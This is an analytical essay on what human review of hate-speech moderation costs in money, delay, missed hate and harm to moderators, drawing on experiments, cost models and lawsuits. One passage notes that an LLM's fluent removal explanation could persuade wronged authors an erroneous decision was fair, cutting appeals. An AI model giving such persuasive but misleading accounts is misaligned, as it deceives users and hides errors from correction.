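*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an automated decision with having no appeal. None of the designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision, but also to the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, neither of which an appeal form can resolve.

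The public seems to care somewhat about who makes a moderation decision, but more about the decision itself. In a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, American Facebook users read moderation decisions attributed at random to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They regarded expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but their agreement with a decision affected their opinion more than its supposed source did.

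Trust and accuracy can therefore change independently. An LLM's fluent explanation might persuade a wronged author that the removal was fair, which would raise trust, reduce appeals and leave the mistake uncorrected. If a notice said bluntly that software had removed the comment and no person had read it, the author might trust the platform less but appeal and get the comment restored. A platform that judged its notices by user satisfaction would choose the fluent explanation. This risk is greater now that Meta's AI assistant can explain removals to users, because Chance and Chang found that new instructions changed an LLM's justifications more than its decisions.

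Meta has to add the text box by the end of March, and could measure errors directly by first giving it to a random half of users. Auditors who didn't know which users had the box would then judge the same number of hate-speech removals from each group, including removals that nobody appealed. Comparing the groups would show how many more harmless posts Meta restored when users had the box, and how many more hateful posts it restored because users falsely claimed to be joking or quoting someone else.

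## What review costs in money, delay and missed hate speech

A platform pays reviewers for every post they read, including the many that its software had already judged correctly. While a post waits for review, users may read hate speech if it stays up, or an innocent author may lose readers if it is hidden. Reviewers also clear some hateful posts by mistake. The expense, the delay and the amount of hate speech missed all depend heavily on which posts the platform sends to reviewers.

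### When a review is worth its price

A platform that has a score for a post can remove the post, leave it up or pay someone to read it. Let *p* be the probability that the post is hateful, *a* the cost of removing a harmless post, *b* the cost of leaving a hateful one up, *c* the price of a review, and *e* the chance that the reviewer gets the post wrong. Averaged over many similar posts, the three options cost:

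- (1 − *p*)*a* for removing the post without review
- *pb* for leaving it up without review
- *c* + *e*[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*] for a review, which includes the reviewer's own mistakes

A review is worth its price if it costs less than the cheaper of the other two options:

*c* + *e*[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*] < min((1 − *p*)*a*, *pb*)

Suppose a reviewer costs $20 an hour, checks 100 posts an hour, and is wrong 10% of the time. Each review then costs $0.20. Suppose also that a wrongful removal costs $4 and a missed hateful post costs $2. These two figures are illustrative, and reflect only a judgement that a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed hateful post.

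| Probability that the post is hateful | Remove | Leave up | Review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.92 | $0.04 | $0.60 | Leave it up |
| 70% | $1.20 | $1.40 | $0.46 | Review it |
| 99% | $0.04 | $1.98 | $0.40 | Remove it |

Only the middle post should go to a human reviewer. If the software leaves up posts with a 2% chance of being hateful, it misjudges about one in fifty of them, while a reviewer would misjudge about one in ten.

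With these values, a review is worthwhile when the probability is between about 27% and 89%. That range would widen to 10–95% if the reviewer never made mistakes, and narrow to 54–76% if the reviewer was wrong 30% of the time. Platforms with poorly trained reviewers therefore have less reason to use human review.

The rule extends one that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule as sending a case to review if its probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This version gives both kinds of mistake a weight of 1 and leaves out mistakes by the reviewer.

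Some evidence supports setting *a* above *b*. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 160 social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Participants objected more when the platform acted against a harmless tweet than when it missed a hateful one. But these were general users, and people in the groups the tweets attacked might have answered differently. If a platform valued both mistakes at $4, it would send reviewers every post the software scored between 15% and 85%, so they would read more of the posts scored as probably harmless.

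The rule also depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. If a classifier gave the comment about the bus a 99% chance of being hateful, the platform would delete it without review. Lammerts and colleagues tested three models and found that a platform should require much higher confidence before accepting a model's decision on data from unfamiliar sources. New slang and new subjects therefore create more work for reviewers even when the number of posts stays the same.

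### Sending reviewers the uncertain posts

Reviewers commonly read the posts with the highest scores first. The rule suggests concentrating on posts that the software is unsure about. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches, using models trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions and tested on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Simulated reviewers received either the comments with the highest toxicity scores or those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic. This value peaks when the model considers a comment equally likely to be toxic or harmless. The simulated reviewers read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

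Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. The system as a whole gained less, about 0.01 in AUC, because people read only a fraction of the comments. When reviewers could read a large share of the comments, choosing those with the highest scores found more mistakes per review, but the system as a whole still performed better with uncertainty.

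The choice also affects wrongly labelled users. A platform that reviews the highest-scoring posts checks those its software is most likely to remove. If it reviews only uncertain posts, the software removes the highest-scoring ones without review. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models can be confidently wrong about reclaimed words and counterspeech, and under this second approach those posts would never reach a reviewer. For platforms where a moderator must approve every removal, they suggest testing review of a mix of high-scoring and uncertain posts.

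Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, asked when a platform should stop reviewing. Their method sends people the least certain cases first and stops when further reviews would correct mistakes no faster than reviews of randomly chosen posts. When people reviewed 23.9% of a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, accuracy rose from 94.1% to 99.37%. The method needed up to 73.3% fewer reviews than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

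Both studies assumed perfect reviewers. In Andersen and Maalej's experiment, the model alone would have been wrong about roughly 22% of the comments that went to review. If reviewers had been wrong about 10% of them, accuracy would have reached about 97.0% instead of 99.37%. If they had been wrong about more than 22%, review would have made the results worse. The TikTok annotators studied by Hakimi and colleagues had implied error rates of at least 19% to 33% on contested topics, so real reviewers could make the results worse.

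### The price of the worked example

In the worked example, the classifier flags 12,370 of a million posts. At $0.20 a review, one reviewer per post costs about $2,474 and three cost $7,422. The two extra reviewers prevent 718 wrongful removals for $4,948, or about $6.89 each. They also catch 173 hateful posts that a single reviewer would have cleared. If a wrongful removal costs $4 and a missed hateful post costs $2, preventing these mistakes saves about $3,200, which is less than the extra reviews cost.

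A platform can cut this cost by asking for extra opinions only when they could change the outcome. If the first two reviewers agree, for instance, a third vote makes no difference. The platform could also accept the first reviewer's decision whenever it clears a post and seek a second opinion only before removing a post, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements.

| Who reads the flagged posts | Cost | Wrongful removals | Hateful posts removed |
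|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $2,474 | 997 | 2,160 |
| Always three reviewers | $7,422 | 279 | 2,333 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | $5,393 | 279 | 2,333 |
| One reviewer, with further opinions only before a removal | $3,328 | 189 | 2,138 |

Asking for further opinions only before removing a post costs $854 more than a single review and prevents 808 wrongful removals, or about $1.06 per wrongful removal prevented. It also removes 22 fewer hateful posts than a single reviewer would. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another.

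The illustrative values also suggest that the platform should review only the flagged posts that are more likely to be hateful, not all of them. On average, a flagged post has a 19% chance of being hateful, below the 27% at which review becomes worthwhile. Leaving all the flagged posts up would cost $4,800 in missed hate speech. Reviewing them all once would cost $6,942, including the cost of reviewers' mistakes. Deleting them all would cost $39,880. If a missed hateful post cost more than about $3, though, reviewing the whole queue would be cheaper than leaving it all up.

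### What review would have cost Twitter

The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues provides the most detailed estimate for a real platform, Twitter. It uses 540,000 tweets from eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. For each language and country, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. The random sample shows how common hate speech is, and the second sample shows how much of users' engagement goes to it. Across the eight languages, people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets on the day sampled.

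The classifiers were poor at separating these from the rest. The researchers measured this by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best score in each language ranged from 0.31 in French to 0.02 in Turkish, with 0.28 in Spanish and 0.11 in English. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no for each tweet, so the researchers could not use it to rank them. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

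The simulation ranked tweets for review by multiplying each classifier score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement. This moved popular tweets up the queue without letting a few viral ones crowd out the rest. Each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators read every tweet, so the platform could decide on about 267 tweets a day per moderator. English-language moderators earned $20 an hour, and the researchers adjusted that wage to local prices for the other languages.

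With the staffing Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The table shows how much it would have cost to prevent more, using Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| | To prevent 80% of engagement with hate | To review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% of revenue | 8.2% of revenue |
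| German | $20.7 million | $13.6 million |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue | 16.6% of revenue |
| Moderators needed for all eight | 21,665 | 26,654 |

Preventing engagement is cheaper overall because a few tweets attract most of it. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had received no engagement after ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. If one moderator read each tweet, at 200 tweets an hour, the cost for all eight languages would fall from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%.

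Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than the estimated 1.3% cost of review in English. The German law in force at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million, more than twice the estimated cost of review in German. The estimated total for all eight languages exceeds the 6% maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act and, given its margin of error, could also exceed Britain's 10%. But that total includes Arabic and Turkish, which are expensive to moderate and largely outside European regulators' jurisdiction.

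A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what a company expects to pay. Germany had imposed its fines for failures of reporting and procedure, and Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than hateful tweets in other languages. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. A company that expects regulators to rarely act could still find it cheaper to employ few reviewers.

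### What the Twitter estimate leaves out

The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read. If a majority of three reviewers missed 2.8% of them, as in the worked example, the reduction in engagement would be about 78% instead of 80%. With a single reviewer who missed 10%, it would be 72%, at a third of the price. Adding two reviewers therefore triples the cost in the simulation without improving its results, because the main benefit of extra reviewers is to prevent mistakes that the simulation doesn't count.

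It also leaves out wrongful removals. If all 21,665 moderators were working, they would decide about 5.8 million tweets a day by majority vote, and at most 225,000 of those could be hateful. If the votes were wrong about 2.8% of the harmless tweets, moderators would wrongly remove about 155,000 a day. That rate is probably too high, since many of the tweets would be obviously harmless, but even at 0.5% they would wrongly remove about 28,000 a day. A platform that spent more on finding hate speech could therefore wrong more authors in total, even with careful reviewers.

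The researchers describe their staffing assumptions as cautious, because few platforms have three people read every tweet. But the wage bill excludes managers, training, offices and software. The ranking also depended on Perspective in all eight languages, and Perspective is about to close. A replacement that ranked tweets less well would leave moderators with more to read.

The simulation also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then treats that same engagement as preventable. A platform couldn't prevent it, because the engagement would already have happened by the time the platform used it to set priorities. Early engagement is a reasonable stand-in for later engagement, but the actual reduction would depend on how quickly moderators reached each tweet.

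The study covers text from a single day in September 2022. Videos take longer to review, and a war or an election could change both the amount of hate speech and the slang in it. The estimate is good evidence that large platforms could afford much more review than Twitter had, but weaker evidence of exactly what that review would cost today or how many users it would protect from being wrongly labelled.

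### The rising price of finding more hate speech

When reviewers start with the posts a classifier scores as most likely to be hateful, each additional hateful post costs more to find because they must read more posts to reach it. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Nigerian Twitter, using a classifier built for Nigerian English and other local languages and a test set of about 30,000 randomly chosen tweets. Reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would find 60% of the hate speech, while reviewing the top 10% would find only 76%.

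Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, and about 0.16% of tweets in the sample were hateful. At $0.20 a review, the costs would be roughly as follows:

| | Tweets to review | Hateful tweets found | Cost per hateful tweet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% | 9,200 | 880 | $2 |
| The next 9% | 82,800 | 240 | $70 |

A small team could handle the top 1%. The cost of extending review to the next 9% would be hard to justify unless the platform considered a missed hateful tweet very harmful. The sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the true figure for the top 1% could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 72%.

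The result also depended on a classifier made for Nigeria. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available models on 240,000 tweets from the same day as the later Twitter study. Reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets found only 20% to 40% of hate speech in most languages and countries. To find more than 80%, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which would be 19,300 a day in Kenya and 5.1 million a day in English. At $0.20 each, the English reviews would cost about $1 million a day.

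In most of the places studied, attacks based on gender or politics made up a larger share of the hateful tweets missed by this kind of triage than of hateful tweets overall. If a platform saves money by reviewing only the highest-scoring posts, women may be harmed more than the average recall figure suggests.

### Languages with too few reviewers

In the Twitter simulation, the reported number of moderators for English, French and German would have prevented a meaningful share of engagement with hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained effectively unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce this engagement in German, but a similar reduction in Arabic would require at least ten times as many. Twitter had not distributed its moderators according to these needs.

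Lower wages for moderators don't fully make up for a weaker classifier. The study assumed an hourly wage of $4.53 for moderators working in Arabic, based on prices in Egypt, compared with $15.15 for German. At that wage, a review in Arabic would cost less than five cents. But the best classifier for Arabic ranked tweets poorly, so moderators would have to read many more harmless tweets for each hateful one they found. Each harmless tweet they read is also one they could remove by mistake.

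A platform could respond by hiring more moderators for Arabic or by improving the classifier. The Nigerian results support improving the classifier, because training on local tweets made it much better at ranking. Annotators also agreed less in Spanish (kappa 0.36) than in Turkish (0.65), so a platform might need more opinions per post, or clearer rules, to reach the same accuracy in Spanish.

### What waiting costs

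Even a large workforce can read only a small part of what people post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer read 800 posts every day of the month, they would cover 0.6% of the total.

A small shortage of reviewers can produce long delays. If the million posts in the worked example came from one day, reading each flagged post once would take between 15 and 16 reviewers, each reading 800 posts a day. With 14 reviewers, the backlog would grow by 1,170 posts a day. After 30 days it would exceed 35,000 posts, and a newly flagged post would wait more than three days if reviewers read posts in order of arrival.

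Delay also makes review more expensive relative to automatic decisions. Suppose a mistake does harm in proportion to the number of people affected while it lasts. If the post with a 70% chance of being hateful stays up and half its potential readers see it before the review, the expected cost of review rises from $0.46 to $1.09, which is still less than the $1.20 for deleting it at once. If more than about 59% would see it first, immediate deletion costs least. A platform with a slow queue therefore has a reason to delete posts that a faster reviewer would have kept up.

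The platform could hide the post while it waits for review. If an innocent author lost half their readers in that time, the expected cost of review would be $1.00, slightly less than if the post stayed up. At these values, leaving the post up would be better if it had less than a two-thirds chance of being hateful.

The order in which reviewers read posts also affects how much harm delays cause. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from keeping a post waiting as proportional to its views, which a platform can't know in advance. Reviewing an old post that nobody opens any more prevents little harm, while a new post may be about to spread widely. Scheduling by expected views protects more readers from hate speech, but if the platform has hidden a little-read post, its author could wait days for a review.

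Fixed thresholds for sending posts to reviewers work poorly when the workload changes. Too many posts are sent on busy days, so the queue grows, and too few on quiet days, when reviewers have time to correct more of the software's mistakes. Lykouris and Weng propose comparing the expected harm from leaving each post to the software with the delay that reviewing it would add to the queue, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. When the queue is long, reviewers receive only the posts on which a mistake would matter most.

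The method also accounts for what the software can learn from a review. A reviewer's decision on a new slang term can help the software classify thousands of later posts, so the review may be worth paying for even if the post has few readers. In the mathematical model, relying entirely on software or entirely on people produces losses that grow in proportion to how long posts attract views. With the method, the guaranteed limit on losses grows only with the square root of that time. The model assumes that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so it too overstates the benefit of sending them difficult cases.

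### Faster reviewers and cheaper ones

A platform can shorten the queue by helping moderators work faster. The structured explanations that Calabrese and colleagues tested on Snapchat moderators saved 1.34 seconds per post, worth about three-quarters of a cent at $20 an hour. For the 12,370 flagged posts in the worked example, they would save about 4.6 hours, or $92.

Differences between moderators were much larger. When they saw only the post, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. Their agreement with the dataset's labels ranged from 73% to 92%. With structured explanations, 36% of moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. All of those who slowed down had seen that version first, so they may still have been getting used to the task.

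The saving might be smaller in practice. The researchers used explanations written by people, with some deliberate errors, because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score of only about 0.53. About 80% of the explanations were correct, and moderators still complained about the errors. They also said that slang, unfamiliar words and missing cultural context most often made them unsure in their regular work. Highlighting the relevant words does little to help with these problems.

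Using LLMs as reviewers could save much more money. Disputed reports put the savings at Meta in the billions of dollars. According to heise online, the first job cuts would be at contractors whose agreements Meta does not renew. Critics inside Meta said the company lacked adequate measures of the LLMs' performance, a claim Meta rejects.

Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the LLM makes. In the worked example, the LLM tested in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* would wrongly remove about 1,795 posts, compared with 997 for one human reviewer. Even if the LLM cost nothing to run, the platform would save only $3.10 for each additional wrongful removal, less than the $4 each one costs in the example. An LLM that made fewer mistakes than people would be cheaper and better, but Meta has not published its error rate for hate speech.

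A platform could also have a person check only the posts the LLM labelled as hate speech. At the error rates from that test, the LLM would pass on about 4,000 of the 12,370 flagged posts, and reviewing them would cost about $800. If the person's mistakes were independent of the LLM's, wrongful removals would fall to about 180, and 1,987 hateful posts would be removed, 173 fewer than with a person working alone. The benefit would be smaller for posts such as the comment about the bus, because people and LLMs both tend to misread accounts of racism.

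## What review costs the people who do it

The $0.20 per review in the earlier examples covers the moderator's time, but not any harm from reading hate speech and watching violent videos all day. Some moderators report distress, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep, and doctors have diagnosed others with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It is much less clear how common such harm is, or how much of it comes from hateful text.

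### Distress among working moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. Most were men, most worked in Asia, and their average age was about 30. They completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, and scales of wellbeing and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering). The table compares their results with those of earlier research that recruited moderators through an anonymous online survey.

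| | Earlier online survey | Survey of one company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Distress score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

An open survey may attract people the job has hurt, which could explain why distress was lower at a company where four in five moderators answered. But the company's moderators were also younger and had been in the role for an average of 21 months, compared with 52 in the earlier sample. A survey of current staff also misses anyone who left because the work made them ill.

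Neither survey had a comparison group of similar workers who don't moderate, so these percentages can't show how much distress the job causes. The link between exposure and distress is more informative. Moderators with daily exposure to content they found distressing scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those exposed weekly or monthly, who scored about the same as those exposed less often. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, location and time in the job, but people who are already distressed may find more of the same material upsetting, which could explain part of the link. Moderation also suits some people. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support, half said the change had improved their wellbeing.

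Clinical diagnoses are more thorough than questionnaires, but they come from people who sought help or went to court. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient at a hospital in Barcelona, a moderator with PTSD. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, cites 140 former moderators at one contractor who were diagnosed with severe PTSD and were claimants in the litigation against Meta in Kenya. Even if every diagnosis is correct, the figure doesn't show what share of all moderators become ill.

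### Hateful text and graphic images

At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 77% of moderators had seen hate speech and 34% had seen child sexual abuse material. They compared moderators by their exposure to distressing content of every kind, so the comparison can't separate the effects of hate speech from those of child sexual abuse material.

*Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well being*, from the outsourcing firm TaskUs, distinguishes between severe and moderate content. Moderators at the firm described child abuse, torture and killing as severe. They regarded bullying and attacks on religion, race, gender or sexual orientation as "moderate-severity" content that caused less immediate distress. TaskUs sells moderation, so it has an interest in reporting that its staff are well, but the ranking is plausible.

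Hateful text may also harm moderators more slowly, by changing what they believe. In interviews for *HateBuffer*, the 2025 study of a tool that alters offensive text, one participant had begun to wonder whether some baseball players had done what angry commenters accused them of. RMIT mentions that misinformation and hate speech had pushed some moderators at one contractor towards extreme views. These are anecdotes, but such a change would affect users too, because annotators with racist beliefs tend to rate harmless posts in African American English as more toxic.

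Hate speech can also hurt moderators more when it attacks a group they belong to. A gay reviewer may be better than most at recognising a friendly use of a slur for gay men, but would have to read the hostile uses as well. A platform that sent all such posts to gay reviewers might make fewer mistakes but do those reviewers more harm.

### Pay, conditions and lawsuits

Contract workers do much of this work, often with less protection than a platform's own employees. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a review of support for people in such jobs, reports that many contract moderators lacked adequate health benefits. One had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

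In the United States, moderators accused Facebook of failing to protect them from psychological injury caused by graphic content. In 2020 the company agreed to a $52 million settlement that included mental health counselling, without a court deciding whether the accusations were true.

The largest disputes are in Kenya. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*). TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya* reports that Sama paid as little as $1.50 an hour, about a third of the lowest wage in the Twitter cost estimate. More than 180 other moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company and that it had never employed the moderators,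 according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. The moderators' lawyer said Meta's offer would not even pay for their mental health care (Africanews, *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely*, 2023). The moderators were seeking $1.6 billion when the Court of Appeal let their cases proceed in September 2024 (TechCabal, *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*, 2024). Rulings due on February 12, 2026 did not come (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The dispute was ongoing in November,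 when a human rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

A Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's work caused their mental health condition. A union has asked another court to cancel 2,062 redundancies at Telus, which lost its contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

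### Quotas, fatigue and mistakes

Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), which describes research led by Tania Chatterjee. That allows about 19 seconds an item if they take no breaks, roughly half the time assumed in the cost examples. To meet their targets, moderators often choose the items that are quickest to assess. Chatterjee's research links this to harmful content staying online and inoffensive content coming down.

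A quota could therefore create the errors that human review is supposed to catch. The comment about the bus takes longer to judge than a plain insult, because the reviewer has to notice who is speaking and why. A hurried reviewer may see only the slur, or accept the classifier's label.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. If the reviewers in the worked example were wrong 10% of the time in the first half of a shift and 20% in the second, wrongful removals would rise from 997 to about 1,496. These error rates are invented, because nobody seems to have published how often moderators wrongly remove posts as hate speech at different hours of a shift or under different quotas. A platform could measure this cheaply by mixing posts with agreed labels into the queue at random times and comparing the results.

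After long exposure to abuse, some moderators become numb and could start to miss it, while others become more sensitive and could remove too much. The average error rate could stay steady even if both happened.

### HateBuffer

HateBuffer covers the target of a comment with a grey box and replaces offensive wording with a milder paraphrase. For instance, a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" becomes one blaming a hidden group for the country's "embarrassing moment". Moderators can click to see the originals.

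The designers tested it on 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated online communities. Each participant judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful, for an imaginary website. One group of 20 saw the original comments with the key words marked. Another saw the comments with their targets hidden, a third saw them with softened wording, and the last used the full tool. In the table, mood scores run from −24 to 24, and higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

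| | Original text | Targets hidden | Wording softened | Full tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, before and after | 12.0, 2.0 | 10.7, 2.7 | 10.4, 0.2 | 10.4, −0.3 |
| Fatigue, before and after | 2.6, 9.1 | 2.3, 6.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 3.8, 10.5 |
| Severity rating of hateful comments, from 1 to 5 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Harmless comments deleted | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
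| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Participants who saw altered comments rated the hate as less severe, and 75% of those asked about softened wording said it had protected them. But mood and fatigue worsened by similar amounts in every group. The designers suggest that participants spent longer on each comment and tried to guess its original wording, which may have cancelled the benefit. A session of under half an hour may also be too short to show protection that would matter over months.

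Mood fell among people who read the original text, which is some evidence that hateful text alone is unpleasant to review. The evidence is limited because no group read only harmless comments, and participants reported their starting mood just after a meditation video, which may have raised it.

The differences in accuracy and recall could all be due to chance. The row for harmless comments can be calculated from those two measures because half the comments were harmless. The full tool's higher recall may have come with three times as many wrongful deletions, though with 20 people in each group this could also be chance. One participant who saw softened wording described deleting comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario", which would increase both recall and wrongful deletions.

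The tool hides details that many wrongful labels depend on. If it softened the slur in the comment about the bus and covered the slur's target, the reviewer might need to reveal both to understand the quotation. One participant opened the original wording only twice, to avoid stress. On appeal, an author might defend the exact words of a post to a moderator who had read a softened version. Softening also made the task about 40% slower, so moderators with a fixed quota might not have time to use it.

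### Blurring, breaks and counselling

Most other tests of protective tools concern images, including tests of greyscale and blurring, which don't help people reviewing hateful text. *Testing Grayscale Interventions to Reduce Negative Emotional Impact on Manual Reviewers* reports that removing colour from images reduced the emotional impact on moderators working through live queues. But *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* found no benefit from either greyscale or blurring. In its first experiment, 309 people acting as moderators saw images in a randomly assigned format, and in its second, 365 people chose the format themselves. The first study had a more realistic setting, but the second also measured intrusive memories, a common symptom of PTSD.

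In a test with 202 online workers, *No evidence of protection* (2026) found that advice to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen did not help. Instructions for managing emotions look more promising. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* reports that adding them to warning screens reduced distress, but the participants were viewing upsetting images, not moderating all day.

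*Awe versus aww* is closer to hate-speech review, because its participants moderated text containing sexism, racism and threats. Looking at pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks brought no benefit, and experienced moderators reacted badly to them. The breaks themselves may still help. *HateBuffer* cites a standard recommendation that reviewers take a break of seven and a half minutes after every 50 minutes of work.

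Spence and DeMarco's survey indirectly supports rotating moderators and limiting their exposure. If daily exposure causes the extra distress, giving each moderator one day of hate speech a week could prevent much of it, even if the team read as many hateful posts as before. No trial appears to have tested this.

The evidence for counselling is mixed. In the same survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. People often seek counselling because they feel bad, so a survey can make it look less useful than it is. Sixty-one per cent of participants said the services made them feel valued or heard, but those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that some moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them, and that talking to colleagues was associated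 with lower distress.

### Whether LLM reviewers would spare people

An LLM can read hate speech in a person's place, and Meta gives relief from repetitive graphic material as one reason for its plan. The link between daily exposure and distress supports this, as does *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026), which found that making decisions about disturbing images did not add to the harm of seeing them. Relief therefore depends on people seeing less of the material, so a supervisor who reads the same posts to check an LLM's decisions would gain little.

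Critics reply that the remaining moderators see a higher proportion of bad or difficult posts. In the worked example, checking 12,370 flagged posts without an LLM takes 15 to 16 reviewers, who each read 800 posts a day, about 155 of them hateful. If people check only the posts that the LLM from *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* labels hateful, about five reviewers are enough, but each reads about 440 hateful posts a day. Together, they still read 92% of the hateful posts that the larger team read. If the LLM instead removed the clearest hate and passed on only doubtful posts, reviewers would read less hate but have harder decisions to make.

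No study seems to have compared moderators' health before and after such a change. Harder cases aren't necessarily worse for everyone. HateBuffer cites evidence that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which they find slow and tiring. But a platform that cut its staff and kept the old quota would give the remaining reviewers harder cases and no more time for each.

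The job losses are better documented. RMIT reports that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, as it adopted new technology. Another 720 jobs were at risk at a Dublin contractor that did moderation and AI training for Meta. Other cuts are weaker evidence that LLMs are replacing moderators. For example, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes layoffs that followed a lost contract, and RMIT describes those workers as annotators.

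LLMs also need people to train and test them, and some of that work is just as unpleasant. Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an early version of ChatGPT. A person who tested Meta's safety guardrails described spending days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile.
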